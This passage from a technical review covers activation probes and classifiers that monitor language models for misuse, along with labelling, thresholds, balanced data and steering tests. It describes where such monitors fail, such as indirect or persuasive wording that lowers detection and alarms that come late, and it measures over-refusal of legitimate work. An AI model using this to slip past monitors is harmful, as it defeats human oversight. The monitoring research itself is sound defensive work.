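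The median gain was 0.074, smaller than the 0.12 difference between the medians 0.44 and 0.32, because the medians come from different models. Gemma-3-27B had the median refusal figure, Gemma-3-4B the median catch for Latent Guard, and Qwen2.5-7B the median gain. The median gain is the better estimate of what a typical model gains, since it compares each monitor with the refusals of the model it monitors.

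### What the gain at the template token consists of

A monitor can beat the refusals only by flagging harmful prompts that count as answered. In a typical model, Latent Guard at the template token missed 6% of the refused harmful prompts, which cost it about 0.32 × 0.06 = 0.02 of the total. It flagged 18% of the answered ones, which added about 0.68 × 0.18 = 0.12. (These inputs are medians too, so the net gain of 0.10 doesn't match 0.074.)

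Most of those "answers" were probably not harmful help. Mishra and colleagues used a phrase search to identify refusals, then had a language model examine 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers. It found real harmful help in only 13. The others mostly gave incomplete or toned-down answers, or declined in words that the search did not recognise. Much of Latent Guard's gain therefore comes from detecting near-refusals and oddly worded refusals that the phrase search misses.

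Two other results support the same conclusion. Four directions built to detect refusal caught 0.40 to 0.45 of the harmful prompts, about as many as Latent Guard, and, as measured by Π, followed each model's own decisions about as closely as Latent Guard did. Training a linear probe at the template token on 2,000 examples per class labelled for harm, rather than 100, lowered its gain over the refusals from 0.082 to −0.025, whereas a probe that was detecting harm should have improved with more harm labels.

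Some of the gain may still be real detection. The 135 replies were a sample of answers in general, not of those that Latent Guard flagged. When the team read the openings of 12 flagged replies, three or four complied outright. That is a higher share than 13 in 135, though 12 openings are too few to estimate the proportion reliably.

The comparison also depends on the mixture of prompts. When a persuasive argument surrounded the harmful request, the refusals caught only 5%, and most activation monitors caught more. When the rewording made only surface changes, such as slang or misspellings, the refusals caught 65%, and most monitors at the instruction token caught less. The choice of harmless prompts matters just as much. With thresholds set on ordinary harmless prompts, the linear probe at the instruction token caught 72% to 79% of the persuasive and jailbreak prompts that the models had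 answered, but also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless ones.

Karne and Mishra's team each studied monitors that score only the request. Scoring the reply as well gives direct evidence of whether the model is helping. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam that scores every token and keeps a running summary of earlier tokens. They replayed earlier attacks on Beam and counted an attack as blocked if the probe raised an alarm by the end of the reply. The estimated share of successful attacks fell from 8.27% to 0.56%.

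That suggests recall on answered requests need not be low. But the attackers in the replay could not adapt to the probe, and an alarm at the end of a reply may come too late. Alfano and colleagues also allowed the probe to flag up to 5% of harmless sessions in a deliberately difficult set. It would presumably flag a smaller share in ordinary traffic, but at 5%, a million harmless sessions would produce 50,000 interruptions.

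### The value of catching refused requests

Karne argues that catching a request the model would refuse anyway adds nothing. That is true for software that only stops harmful replies, but a team looking for persistent misusers can use refused requests as evidence of repeated violations. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated policy violations among the grounds for banning an account.

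In the opening example, suppose 50 misusers send the 1,000 harmful requests, 20 each, and the model refuses 18 of each person's requests and answers two. Each misuser would cause, on average, about 16 alarms on refused requests and fewer than one on answered requests. If the team reviewed every account with at least five alarms, it would almost certainly find all 50. Of the 9,990 innocent users with 100 requests each, about 0.3%, or 34 people, would reach five alarms by chance. The team would review 84 accounts instead of 10,820 alarms, and most of those accounts would belong to misusers.

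Reviewing users only after they reach five alarms works only if each legitimate user triggers few false alarms and misusers send many openly harmful requests. A toxicologist whose ordinary questions trigger the monitor 5% of the time has a 56% chance of reaching five alarms in 100 requests. If 500 people sent two harmful requests each, none would reach five alarms. A misuser who phrases every request indirectly would trigger fewer alarms and get more answers.

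The stronger objection is that the developer may not need a probe for this, because it could count refusals instead. Each misuser would have 18 refusals, and if the model wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests, about 34 innocent users would again reach five. A probe helps only if it separates the harmful requests the model refuses from the harmless ones it refuses, or catches misuse attempts that the model answers. A probe that detects the model's plan to refuse is poorly suited to the first task because it would also flag the harmless requests the model wrongly refuses.

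### Why AUROC does not rank alarm policies

A review team has to choose an alarm policy, which consists of a threshold, a way to combine repeated scores and a response to each alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still lead to a useless policy.

One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which malicious instructions arrive through an agent's tools. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations predicted whether the agent would follow the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts. Gao set the threshold on separate data so that at most 5% of cases should cause a false alarm, counting all ten attempts at each case together. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent acted unsafely.

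A simple set of scores can produce the same combination. Suppose 8 out of 100 harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 92 score below them all. A harmful case then beats a random harmless one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold low enough to catch a harmful case also flags all eight high-scoring harmless ones, so a budget of five false alarms catches nothing. (Gao's test had the added complication that the AUROC counted single attempts while the budget counted cases.)

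The probe with the higher AUROC can also be the worse choice at a fixed review budget. In a test of predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse, Gao trained a second probe to do well at false-positive rates below 10%. It had a lower AUROC than the first probe (0.918 against 0.934), but under a 10% budget it had higher recall (0.81 against 0.78) and fewer false alarms. The example was exploratory, and a version designed for a 5% budget lowered recall instead.

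Repeated checks use up a budget quickly. If each check has a false-positive rate p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. Keeping that chance at 5% over ten checks requires a rate of only about 0.5% per check. If the errors coincide perfectly, however, a 5% rate per check gives a 5% chance for the whole task, so a developer can't predict how many tasks the monitor will interrupt from the per-check rate alone.

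The threshold may also flag a larger share of safe cases in new traffic than it was set to allow. Thresholds that Gao set for a 10% budget on AgentDojo flagged 19% to 20% of safe cases in the test. In Karne's results for ordinary chats, thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another. A review team staffed for the first collection would receive two to four times as many false alarms from the second.

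Setting a threshold for a small false-alarm budget takes a lot of harmless data. Suppose the developer puts the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases and wants 95% confidence that it will flag no more than a share α of new ones. Then m must be at least log(0.05)/log(1 − α), which is 59 cases for a 5% budget, 299 for 1%, and about 6,000 for 0.05%. Gao's test with web-browsing agents had only 23 harmless cases, so the procedure set no threshold. The test had zero false alarms for that reason, so the result is not evidence about the probe.

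Some monitors cannot catch any attacks within some review budgets, however much data there is. Pramod and colleagues tested an intent monitor on prompt injections, and it gave 63% of harmless conversations the maximum score. Any threshold low enough to catch an attack therefore also flags at least those 63%.

A policy that meets its budget may still not be worth running. Gao suggests assigning a benefit to each detection and a loss to each false alarm, then choosing the threshold that maximises total benefit minus total loss and the cost of the monitor. Ignoring running costs, blocking in the opening example is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping one harmful answer outweighs the harm of interrupting about 500 harmless requests. The benefit may easily be large enough if the answer would help with a nerve agent, but too small if it would help with a minor fraud. Gao did not measure the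 cost of human review or the losses from blocking, so the experiments show how often the alarms are right but not whether they are worth having.

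## Changing what a probe detects through labels and training data

Moving a probe's threshold trades false alarms against misses but doesn't change which exchanges score highest. To change that, a developer has to retrain the probe with different labels, examples or loss function.

### Where each kind of label puts a refusal

The unit of text that a developer labels largely determines whether a probe learns to raise an alarm when a user asks for a ricin recipe and the model declines.

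| Unit labelled | Label for the refused ricin request | What the probe learns to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | harmful | misuse attempts |
| Whole exchange | harmful or harmless, depending on the developer's rule | misuse attempts or harmful output |
| Span (a request, an action, an explanation) | request harmful, refusal harmless | both, each in its own place |
| Token | same as the span or text it came from | depends on where the label came from |

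Giving every token the label of its whole completion, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* does, provides no more information about where the harm is than a single label would.

Any label that depends on the reply needs a rule for mixed replies. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort thousands of replies under written criteria. A disclaimer followed by the requested instructions counts as compliance, and so does a story that contains the harmful details. A reply that stays on the topic but gives nothing usable counts as a refusal. The criteria were written to measure behaviour, but they would also suit training data for a harmful-output probe, because replies that discuss a dangerous subject without giving usable details would become negative examples.

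Developers can also generate refusals and answers to the same request. *HarmBench* (2024) collected training data for its classifier using templates that instruct a model to carry out a request, do only part of it, refuse it, or claim to refuse and then comply. As in the earlier example with T and C, the request alone no longer predicts the label. For a probe, the developer should remove the template and run only the original request and the reply through the monitored model. Otherwise the probe could predict the label from the words "please refuse".

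### The Constitutional Classifiers++ probe

Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe to score every token, using labels that cover whole exchanges. Their linear probe takes as input the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one vector, and gives token t a score z(t). They made two changes to ordinary training.

One change is to average the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

m(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

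If 15 of 16 tokens score −4 each, the other has to score above 60 to bring the average above zero, so a single alarming word rarely triggers an alarm. When the probe is in use, the team replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

The other change concerns how much each position counts in the loss. The penalty at a position is the usual logistic one, computed from m(t). Instead of averaging these penalties equally, the team weights them by

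w(t) = e^m(t) / (sum of e^m(s) over all positions s)

This is a softmax, and it gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring positions. For example, an invented text might have 100 positions, 99 with m = −4 and one with m = 4.

| Label of the text | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.06 | 3.89 |
| Harmful | 3.98 | 0.15 |

Softmax weighting gives the one high score in the harmless text 97% of the weight, so the loss is large. With equal weights, the error would barely affect the loss, even though a single score above the threshold is enough to cut off a reply. In the harmful text, equal weights penalise the probe heavily for low scores at 99 positions that may well be harmless. Softmax weighting gives those positions little weight, so the probe can keep its score low until the harm appears. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, each change reduced the share that got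 past the probe, and the two together reduced it most.

This loss makes the labelling of refusals important. Suppose the training data contain the ricin request twice, once with an answer and once with a refusal. If the developer labels the refused copy harmless, a high score on the request raises the loss on that copy, while the probe can reach a low loss on the answered copy by scoring only the reply highly. The probe should then learn to keep its score low until the reply. If the developer labels both copies harmful, the probe can reach a low loss on both by scoring the request highly.

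Cunningham and colleagues don't state how they labeled refused requests. They define a positive exchange as one with "harmful content requiring refusal", which could describe either a request or a reply. Other details suggest that their monitors respond to requests. Their exchange classifiers assess the prompt before the reply begins, and the team found that classifiers trained on inputs worked well on whole exchanges without special training. The team trained the probe on the same collection of exchanges, using probabilities from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 as labels. The jailbreak tests don't show whether the monitors flag refusals, because the team filtered out refusals when it counted successful attacks. So the system may well flag some correct refusals, but the published figures don't show how many.

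The table compares the full system with three designs that have no probe. Computation is relative to the oldest design.

| System | Computation | Share of production queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

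The probe mainly reduced cost. The 0.05% flag rate is much lower than the 0.38% that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported for the original system in *Constitutional Classifiers*, but two of the designs without a probe flagged even less. The rates come from different periods of traffic, so small differences may not mean much. When the team set the probe and text classifiers to each flag 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

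### Asking for more than one suspicious passage

Adding more harmless science to the training data can reduce false alarms on science. Sharma and colleagues generated their examples from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless categories. In preliminary experiments, they reduced false alarms by adding harmless categories that an earlier classifier had refused too often and then retraining.

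He, Sel and colleagues argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that data alone won't fix false alarms. They point out that false alarms persisted even though the Constitutional Classifiers++ data included plenty of harmless specialist text. They attribute this to the softmax, which lets a few high-scoring positions determine the loss.

Their probe keeps the 16-token averages but computes its training loss from the mean of the eight highest. Training therefore pushes the probe to give high scores to eight windows in a harmful exchange, and low scores to even the eight most suspicious windows in a harmless one. For harmless exchanges only, they add a small penalty on the variance of the window scores, weighted toward suspicious windows. This discourages a sharp peak over one technical term. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well usually made detection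 worse, perhaps because real harm can appear in several separate places.

The design discourages alarms based on one word but doesn't rule them out. The windows overlap, and each word normally falls in 16 of them, so one word's extreme score could raise all eight of the highest-scoring windows. The eight-window rule also applies only during training. In use, the probe relies on a moving average, like the method it was meant to improve on.

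On biology, the gains were large at low false-positive rates. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%, but He and colleagues report that recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 35.55%, by which they apparently mean percentage points. They also use a version of AUROC that covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale.

| Training method, Llama-3.1-8B on biology | Log-scale AUROC |
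|---|---|
| Softmax weights | 65.4% |
| Softmax weights and variance penalty | 69.0% |
| Eight highest windows | 78.8% |
| Eight highest windows and variance penalty | 82.2% |

On chemistry, the same change added only 1.7 to 2.8 points across three models in the paper's detailed comparison, although its main text reports gains of up to 7.9 points. Reading the outputs of the MLP modules instead of the residual stream made a bigger difference there, of 6.6 to 12 points.

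He and colleagues also tested the probes on 448 innocent prompts containing the names of dangerous agents, such as crossword clues and requests to fix a typo. Every probe and a fine-tuned text classifier did worse on these than on the main biology tests. The new method beat the softmax version by 1.5 points of ordinary AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3. Most of the probes still raised false alarms on questions about how to win *Plague Inc.*, a game in which players spread a disease. A long conversation about a game or a laboratory can contain eight suspicious windows without any harmful intent, and so can a refusal that explains in detail why a request is dangerous. Because the labels still cover whole exchanges, the method does not directly train the probe to treat that explanation differently.

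### Labelling the harmful spans

Alfano and colleagues label the spans instead in their November 2026 work on cyber misuse. They list six earlier probes for comparison, four of which were trained on one label per turn or per conversation. The other two had finer labels but were built to detect misalignment and hallucination rather than misuse.

A language model labels each conversation by first dividing it into chunks, each with one request, action or explanation. For each chunk, it then works through a fixed series of questions about the company's cyber policy, using only the conversation up to that point. If an answer is unclear, the model can work through more specific questions or follow both branches. If the branches lead to different verdicts, the chunk stays unlabelled and adds nothing to the loss, but it still provides context for later tokens. The training set has about a million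 labelled chunks, of which 22% are harmful.

Under this scheme, a refused attack consists of a harmful request followed by a harmless reply. Alfano and colleagues want the probe to alert on the request, then give a lower score when the model refuses. They set separate thresholds for requests and the model's assistance, so a developer can respond differently to each kind of alarm. The loss gives harmful and harmless chunks equal total weight and uses a softmax within each chunk. A high score during a refusal therefore increases the loss substantially, however harmful the rest of the conversation is.

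With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3 reading the text. The probe had been trained for the task and Kimi K3 had only been prompted, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using activations instead of text. The test excluded chunks that the labelling model couldn't classify, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

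The team trained probes of the same design on either chunk labels or one label per conversation. In all three matched comparisons, probes trained on chunk labels were better at locating harmful requests and harmful assistance, but those trained on conversation labels were better at ranking whole conversations. If a developer only wants to know which conversations to review, the simpler conversation labels may be the better choice.

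The probe flagged 5.44% of harmless test conversations. That figure excludes false alarms on refused attacks, because a conversation with a harmful request counts as harmful even if the model refuses. Refused attacks are included only in the chunk-level results, where they are pooled with all other harmless chunks. The probe detected harmful requests more reliably than harmful assistance, though the gap was narrower at the 5% setting.

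The false alarm rate varied a lot with the kind of harmless traffic. At the same setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions but 5.73% of 750 legitimate cybersecurity requests. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03% of the coding sessions and 2.93% of the cybersecurity requests, although it scored each coding session as a whole, while the probe scored every token.

### Legitimate security work and the Gemini probes

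The gap between coding and security traffic also appears in Google's account of its Gemini probes, where it is partly deliberate. Kramár and colleagues use "overtriggering" to mean alarms on ordinary traffic unrelated to security. They call legitimate security requests "hard negatives", such as a question about how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. Their measure of total error gives overtriggering a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and alarms on hard negatives a weight of 2. They consider it acceptable to misclassify hard negatives occasionally, but almost never ordinary traffic.

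The table shows the results for the type of probe they selected, before and after they reduced the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1.

| | Weight 5 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Short security requests flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Multi-turn security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 39.4% |

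With the weight at 5, a short security request was almost ten times as likely to cause a false alarm as an ordinary prompt. The security sets seem to be small, since the percentages match 10 of 149 prompts and 7 of 61 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, also wrongly flagged 14.1% of the short security requests and 19.7% of the conversations.

According to the paper's overview of its data, the team used hard negatives for training and testing but not for validation, which it used to choose the threshold. If so, alarms on legitimate security work did not directly affect the threshold, whatever their weight. A developer with many security professionals as customers would want to add such requests to the validation set and weight them more heavily.

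### Karne's lesson in balanced data

Adding the wrong hard negatives can do more harm than leaving them out. Karne showed this by retraining Qwen3Guard, a text classifier that reads only the prompt. Karne drew the training data from 450 of the 647 harmful requests described earlier and used the other 197 for testing. Karne calls the indirect, direct and blunt versions of a request a "ladder". After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of ordinary chats.

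| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | Safe XSTest prompts flagged | Mean recall on 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 0.24 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.44 |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary chats | 0.42 | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus OR-Bench hard negatives | 0.04 | 0.0% | 9.6% | 0.33 |
| Harmful ladders, ordinary chats | 0.98 | 16.1% | 11.2% | 0.64 |
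| Harmful and harmless ladders | 0.89 | 1.1% | 9.4% | 0.55 |
| Both ladders, plus OR-Bench hard negatives | 0.91 | 2.1% | 8.3% | 0.44 |

Training on harmful ladders raised recall from 0.24 to 0.98, but every indirect prompt in the guard's training data was harmful. The guard therefore learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, and it flagged 16% of harmless prompts rewritten in that style. Karne then rewrote 450 harmless chats at the same three levels and used them as the harmless training examples. Indirect wording no longer predicted the label, and the false-positive rate on indirect prompts fell to 1.1%, with recall at 0.89.

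The OR-Bench prompts, which are all labelled safe and often worded indirectly, had the opposite effect. When Karne added 1,350 of them to the harmful requests in their original wording, the guard apparently learned that indirect requests near a dangerous subject are safe. Recall fell from 0.42 to 0.04, and the guard detected none of the persuasively worded requests in the other test sets. When the training data included both ladders, the same prompts didn't lower recall on the test ladders, but they eliminated the entire gain on the other test sets.

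These are cases of shortcut learning, and Karne's remedy is to include every style of wording in both the harmful and harmless training examples. Alarming words needed the same treatment, because fine-tuning on harmful text made the guard flag about a tenth of XSTest's safe prompts. Karne added a graded set of safe requests containing alarming words, and a penalty for shifting harmless prompts' scores away from the original guard's. This halved the false-alarm rate on those prompts to 4.8%, with recall at 0.88, though recall on persuasively worded requests fell by 13 points.

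Hard negatives, which are safe requests with alarming words, can't replace ordinary text in the training data. In one run where all the harmless examples were hard negatives, the guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary chats a score near the maximum. To keep false alarms on these chats at 1%, Karne had to raise the threshold to 0.9995, which lowered recall to 0.40.

The main pattern held for Llama Guard 3. Harmful ladders raised recall from 0.05 to 0.99, but false alarms on indirect harmless prompts reached 38% before Karne added the harmless ladder. Recall would probably be lower on real traffic, because the same rewriting procedure produced both the training and test ladders. On the 24 other test sets, the balanced ladders raised mean recall by only 0.11.

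### What it would take to do this with a probe

Karne didn't retrain any probes, and the result may not carry over to them, because fine-tuning changed the guard's own activations. Among indirectly worded requests, those that Gemma refused and those it answered were 0.72 standard deviations apart along the guard's harm direction before fine-tuning, and 0.12 apart after fine-tuning on both ladders. Training a probe leaves the model's weights fixed, so the probe can only use distinctions that the activations already contain.

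Balanced data can still help the probe choose among those distinctions. If indirect wording shifts harmful and harmless activations by the same vector, that vector cancels out of a difference of means. The probe's score can still change with the wording if the remaining direction overlaps with that vector, but logistic regression can learn weights that overlap with it less. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, more training data moved the linear probes' false alarms from prompts with violent words to harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. In Karne's terms, prompts in that style would also need to appear under both labels.

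To test the approach, a developer could run both sets of ladders through the protected model and train a probe on its activations. Using held-out requests, the developer could then measure the same things as Karne: recall on the requests that the model answers, and false alarms on indirect harmless prompts and on safe prompts with alarming words. Comparing the probe with a text classifier trained on the same ladders would show whether the activations add anything.

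A probe meant to detect harmful replies also needs a balanced set of replies. Each harmful request should appear with a harmful answer and with a refusal, and some of the refusals should name the danger and explain it. The harmless examples should include useful answers about the same subjects. Labeling individual spans of text would let the developer mark a request as harmful without also marking its refusal as harmful. The replies needn't all come from the protected model. Alfano and colleagues ran conversations generated by other models through Beam to collect its activations.

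If no probe can separate the two sides of the ladders, the model's activations may not distinguish intent from wording clearly enough. The developer would then have to fine-tune the model itself or give up most of the probe's compute savings by running a separate classifier.

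## Testing a direction by adding it to the activations

A probe trained on good labels and balanced data can still detect a signal that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Training a probe shows only that some weighted sum of the activation's entries predicts the label. The model's later layers may use a different sum, or not use the property at all. To test this, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

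### Readable signals that a model does not use

Suppose an activation has two numbers that rise and fall together across all the training examples, and the later layers make the model refuse whenever the first exceeds 2. A probe that reads only the second number can be perfectly accurate. But if a researcher raises the second number and leaves the first alone, the model's behavior doesn't change.

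A probe can read information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, gives this as one reason why accurate probes are weak evidence about mechanisms. Experiments have found cases of it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small models that process nested brackets. Probes could read three properties of the sequence, including how deeply the brackets were nested, but the models used only one, the identity of the most recent bracket still open.

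*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some middle-layer activations between images changed the answers of vision models that count objects, even though probes recovered little about the count from those activations. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but swapping the activations no longer affected the answer.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between the features a truth probe weights heavily and those that matter most to a language model's answer. They ranked the SAE features of Gemma-2-9B in two ways: by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The two top-200 lists had 22 features in common, compared with about two expected by chance. The probe therefore found some of the features the model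 uses, but most of those it weighted heavily were not among the ones that mattered most to the answer.

### The steering formula and sufficiency

Steering replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h' = h + αd

where d is the direction under test and α sets the strength and sign of the push. The later layers then run as usual on the changed activation. Researchers repeat this for a range of α, including negative values, and measure the behaviour each time. If d carries a signal that promotes refusal, refusals should become more common as α rises and less common as it falls below zero.

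The value of α means little by itself, because a push of length 5 is large for activations of length 10 but small for activations of length 500. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports the length of the push divided by the average length of the activations at the layer where it is added.

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it to the activations produces the behaviour. Testing this in practice requires a comparison. The LessWrong post *Probing is not enough* calls a direction sufficient only if adding it changes behaviour more than adding a random direction, a perpendicular direction or the same direction at the wrong layer, and the effect grows with the steering strength α. The result applies only to the model, layer, prompts and strengths tested, and doesn't show whether the model uses that direction when nobody is steering it.

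The post applies this standard to a probe that predicted, with an AUROC of 1.00, whether a prompt implied that the model was being monitored. Steering along the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour no more than steering along a random direction did. The probe had apparently learned to recognise one tag in the prompt, because deleting the tag cut its AUROC to 0.50. But the failed steering test is less informative than it looks, because the behaviour almost never occurred under any condition.

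A refusal direction did better on the same tests, but only when it was added. Adding it raised refusals to 98%, at least 34 percentage points above every control. Subtracting it changed the refusal rate by 18 points, but a perpendicular direction changed it by 17. Without that control, the 18-point change would have looked like an effect specific to the refusal direction.

### What the controls are for

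Adding any large enough vector to the activations disturbs a model, so researchers compare the effect of d with that of random directions of equal length. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo towards or away from "social" events in stories. At one high strength, a random direction lowered the share of social outputs by 6.6 percentage points, and steering away from social events lowered it by a further 17.8 points. Comparing only with the unsteered model would have made the whole drop of about 24 points look like an effect of the social direction.

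But random directions are a weak baseline. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any particular direction is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016. Adding a random direction therefore barely changes whatever signal drives the behaviour, and nearly any direction built from relevant examples will change it more.

A harder control builds directions from the same examples with the labels scrambled. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that this control can be too strict, because many scrambled directions remain similar to the original. In its test on Qwen3-14B, a quarter of the scrambled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. Every scrambled direction that exceeded the original's average effect had a cosine above 0.80, so these were near-copies of the original. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines alongside the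 results.

Vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts, so Raj also matched controls by how much they changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts. These controls were random directions and directions from shuffled labels. Across four models and seven behaviours, the steering directions still had clearly larger effects than the controls.

Researchers also have to check that the model still produces coherent output. Gibberish contains no stock refusal phrases, so a search for them would count it as compliance, much as it did when Zhao's team removed the formatting tokens. Tiwari and colleagues interpret a change in behaviour only if the model still answers "True" or "False". This test is simple because those are the only valid answers. For open-ended replies, a person or another model has to judge whether the output is coherent.

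Finally, steering can affect more than the behaviour being tested. Raj chose each steering strength to keep accuracy on three general benchmarks from falling by more than a set limit, then checked the choice on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings stayed within the limit and changed the behaviour as intended. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did.

General benchmarks can miss damage to behaviours related to the one being steered. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models mostly kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests. Under jailbreak prompts, though, the share of safe responses from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55% to between 25% and 36%, depending on the steering method. Without the jailbreak tests, the directions would have seemed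 to affect only over-refusal.

The answer format can also make steering results misleading. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured steering effects on questions with paired answer options. The average effect, relative to random directions, was large with the original answer encoding and about zero when the encoding was reversed. A direction that represented only the meaning of the answer should have worked in both cases.

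### Choosing a direction by what it does

Researchers can also use steering to choose a direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this for refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Their work led to much of the later research on refusal directions, including the comparisons with harm directions described earlier.

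They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer and every template token. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate directions. Testing how well each candidate separated new harmful requests from harmless ones would have ruled out few of them, because every activation monitor that Mishra and colleagues tested did this almost perfectly on ordinary prompts.

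Instead, Arditi and colleagues scored each candidate on separate prompts by its effects:

- how far removing it reduced the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests
- whether adding it made refusal more likely than not on harmless requests
- how much removing it changed the model's next-word probabilities on harmless requests.

They measured the tendency to refuse using p, the total probability of first words that typically open a refusal. The score is log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is one half. A candidate direction passed if adding it to the activations on harmless requests gave a score above zero, and removing it on those requests left the next-word probabilities nearly unchanged. Of the directions that passed, they kept the one whose removal had the largest effect on refusal.

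They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction from these layers might directly promote the opening words of a refusal, such as "I", without representing anything more general. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, since earlier layers can also promote particular words.

The chosen direction came from about a quarter of the way through the network in Llama-2-70B and more than three quarters of the way through in Qwen-72B. Nine of the 13 chosen directions came from the last template token. How well the directions induced refusal also varied. The average score on harmless requests was 7.7 for Llama-3-8B, equivalent to a refusal probability of 99.95%, but only 0.13 for Llama-3-70B, equivalent to 53%. The procedure ranked candidates by the effect of removing them, so a direction that barely passed the addition test could still be chosen.

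This selection shows that a direction affects refusal, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. When they asked Gemma 7B to list the benefits of yoga and added the direction to its activations, the model declined and called yoga "dangerous and potentially harmful". That could mean that adding the direction made yoga seem dangerous, or that the model was already refusing and produced a reason to match.

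Features can also be selected by their activity. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) first looked for SAE features in Qwen3 models that were often and strongly active on the words of a refusal, then used steering to test whether those features could cause one. DeLeeuw's "refusal" features show why the steering test matters, since they were active in nearly every answer.

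### Features that lead to refusal

The refusal direction can also serve as a starting point for finding what makes a model refuse a particular request. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* looked for such causes in Gemma 2 2B, using Arditi's direction at layer 15 and SAE features at layer 5. For each feature j, the project computed

g_j = d_j · (sum over the prompt's tokens of the gradient of r·h)

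Here d_j is the feature's direction, r·h is the reading along the refusal direction just before the reply, and the gradient gives the change to a layer-5 activation that would raise this reading fastest. If g_j is 0.5, adding a small amount ε of the feature to every prompt token raises the refusal reading by about 0.5ε. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so the project then added the top features to the prompt's tokens, but not the reply's, and read the replies. It set each feature's strength to its highest recorded activation.

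One prompt asked how to run a wet-lab experiment on the effects of a new bacterium. Gemma normally helps with this, but when an "infectious disease" feature was added, it declined to give instructions for work involving "a potentially dangerous pathogen". Another prompt asked how to get a client to pay for a service, and adding a "scam" feature made the model refuse to explain how to scam people. In the project's comparison, randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal reading.

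The content of a refusal suggests what a feature contributed, but it can mislead. Adding the refusal direction alone to the wet-lab prompt also produced a warning about dangerous bacteria, so that warning doesn't show what the "infectious disease" feature contributed. On the payment question, the refusal direction alone also made the model mention fraud, although the model still called charging for a service legitimate. With the "scam" feature, the model replied as if the user had asked how to scam people. The evidence covers only three prompts, which the project wrote to be near the border between refusal and compliance, and the project chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

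In the wet-lab case, the "infectious disease" feature influences refusal, at least when someone adds it at high strength, but this causal evidence doesn't make it a good sign of harmful intent. The feature represents a subject, so a monitor that raised an alarm whenever it was active would routinely flag epidemiologists. The feature may help explain why models refuse some harmless biology questions.

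### Pushing a guard model towards bluntness

Karne used steering to test whether blunt wording alone makes a guard model treat a request as harmful. Earlier measurements had shown that as the wording of requests gets blunter, Qwen3Guard flags more of them and its activations move further along a harm direction. That correlation doesn't show whether the change in activations causes the change in verdict.

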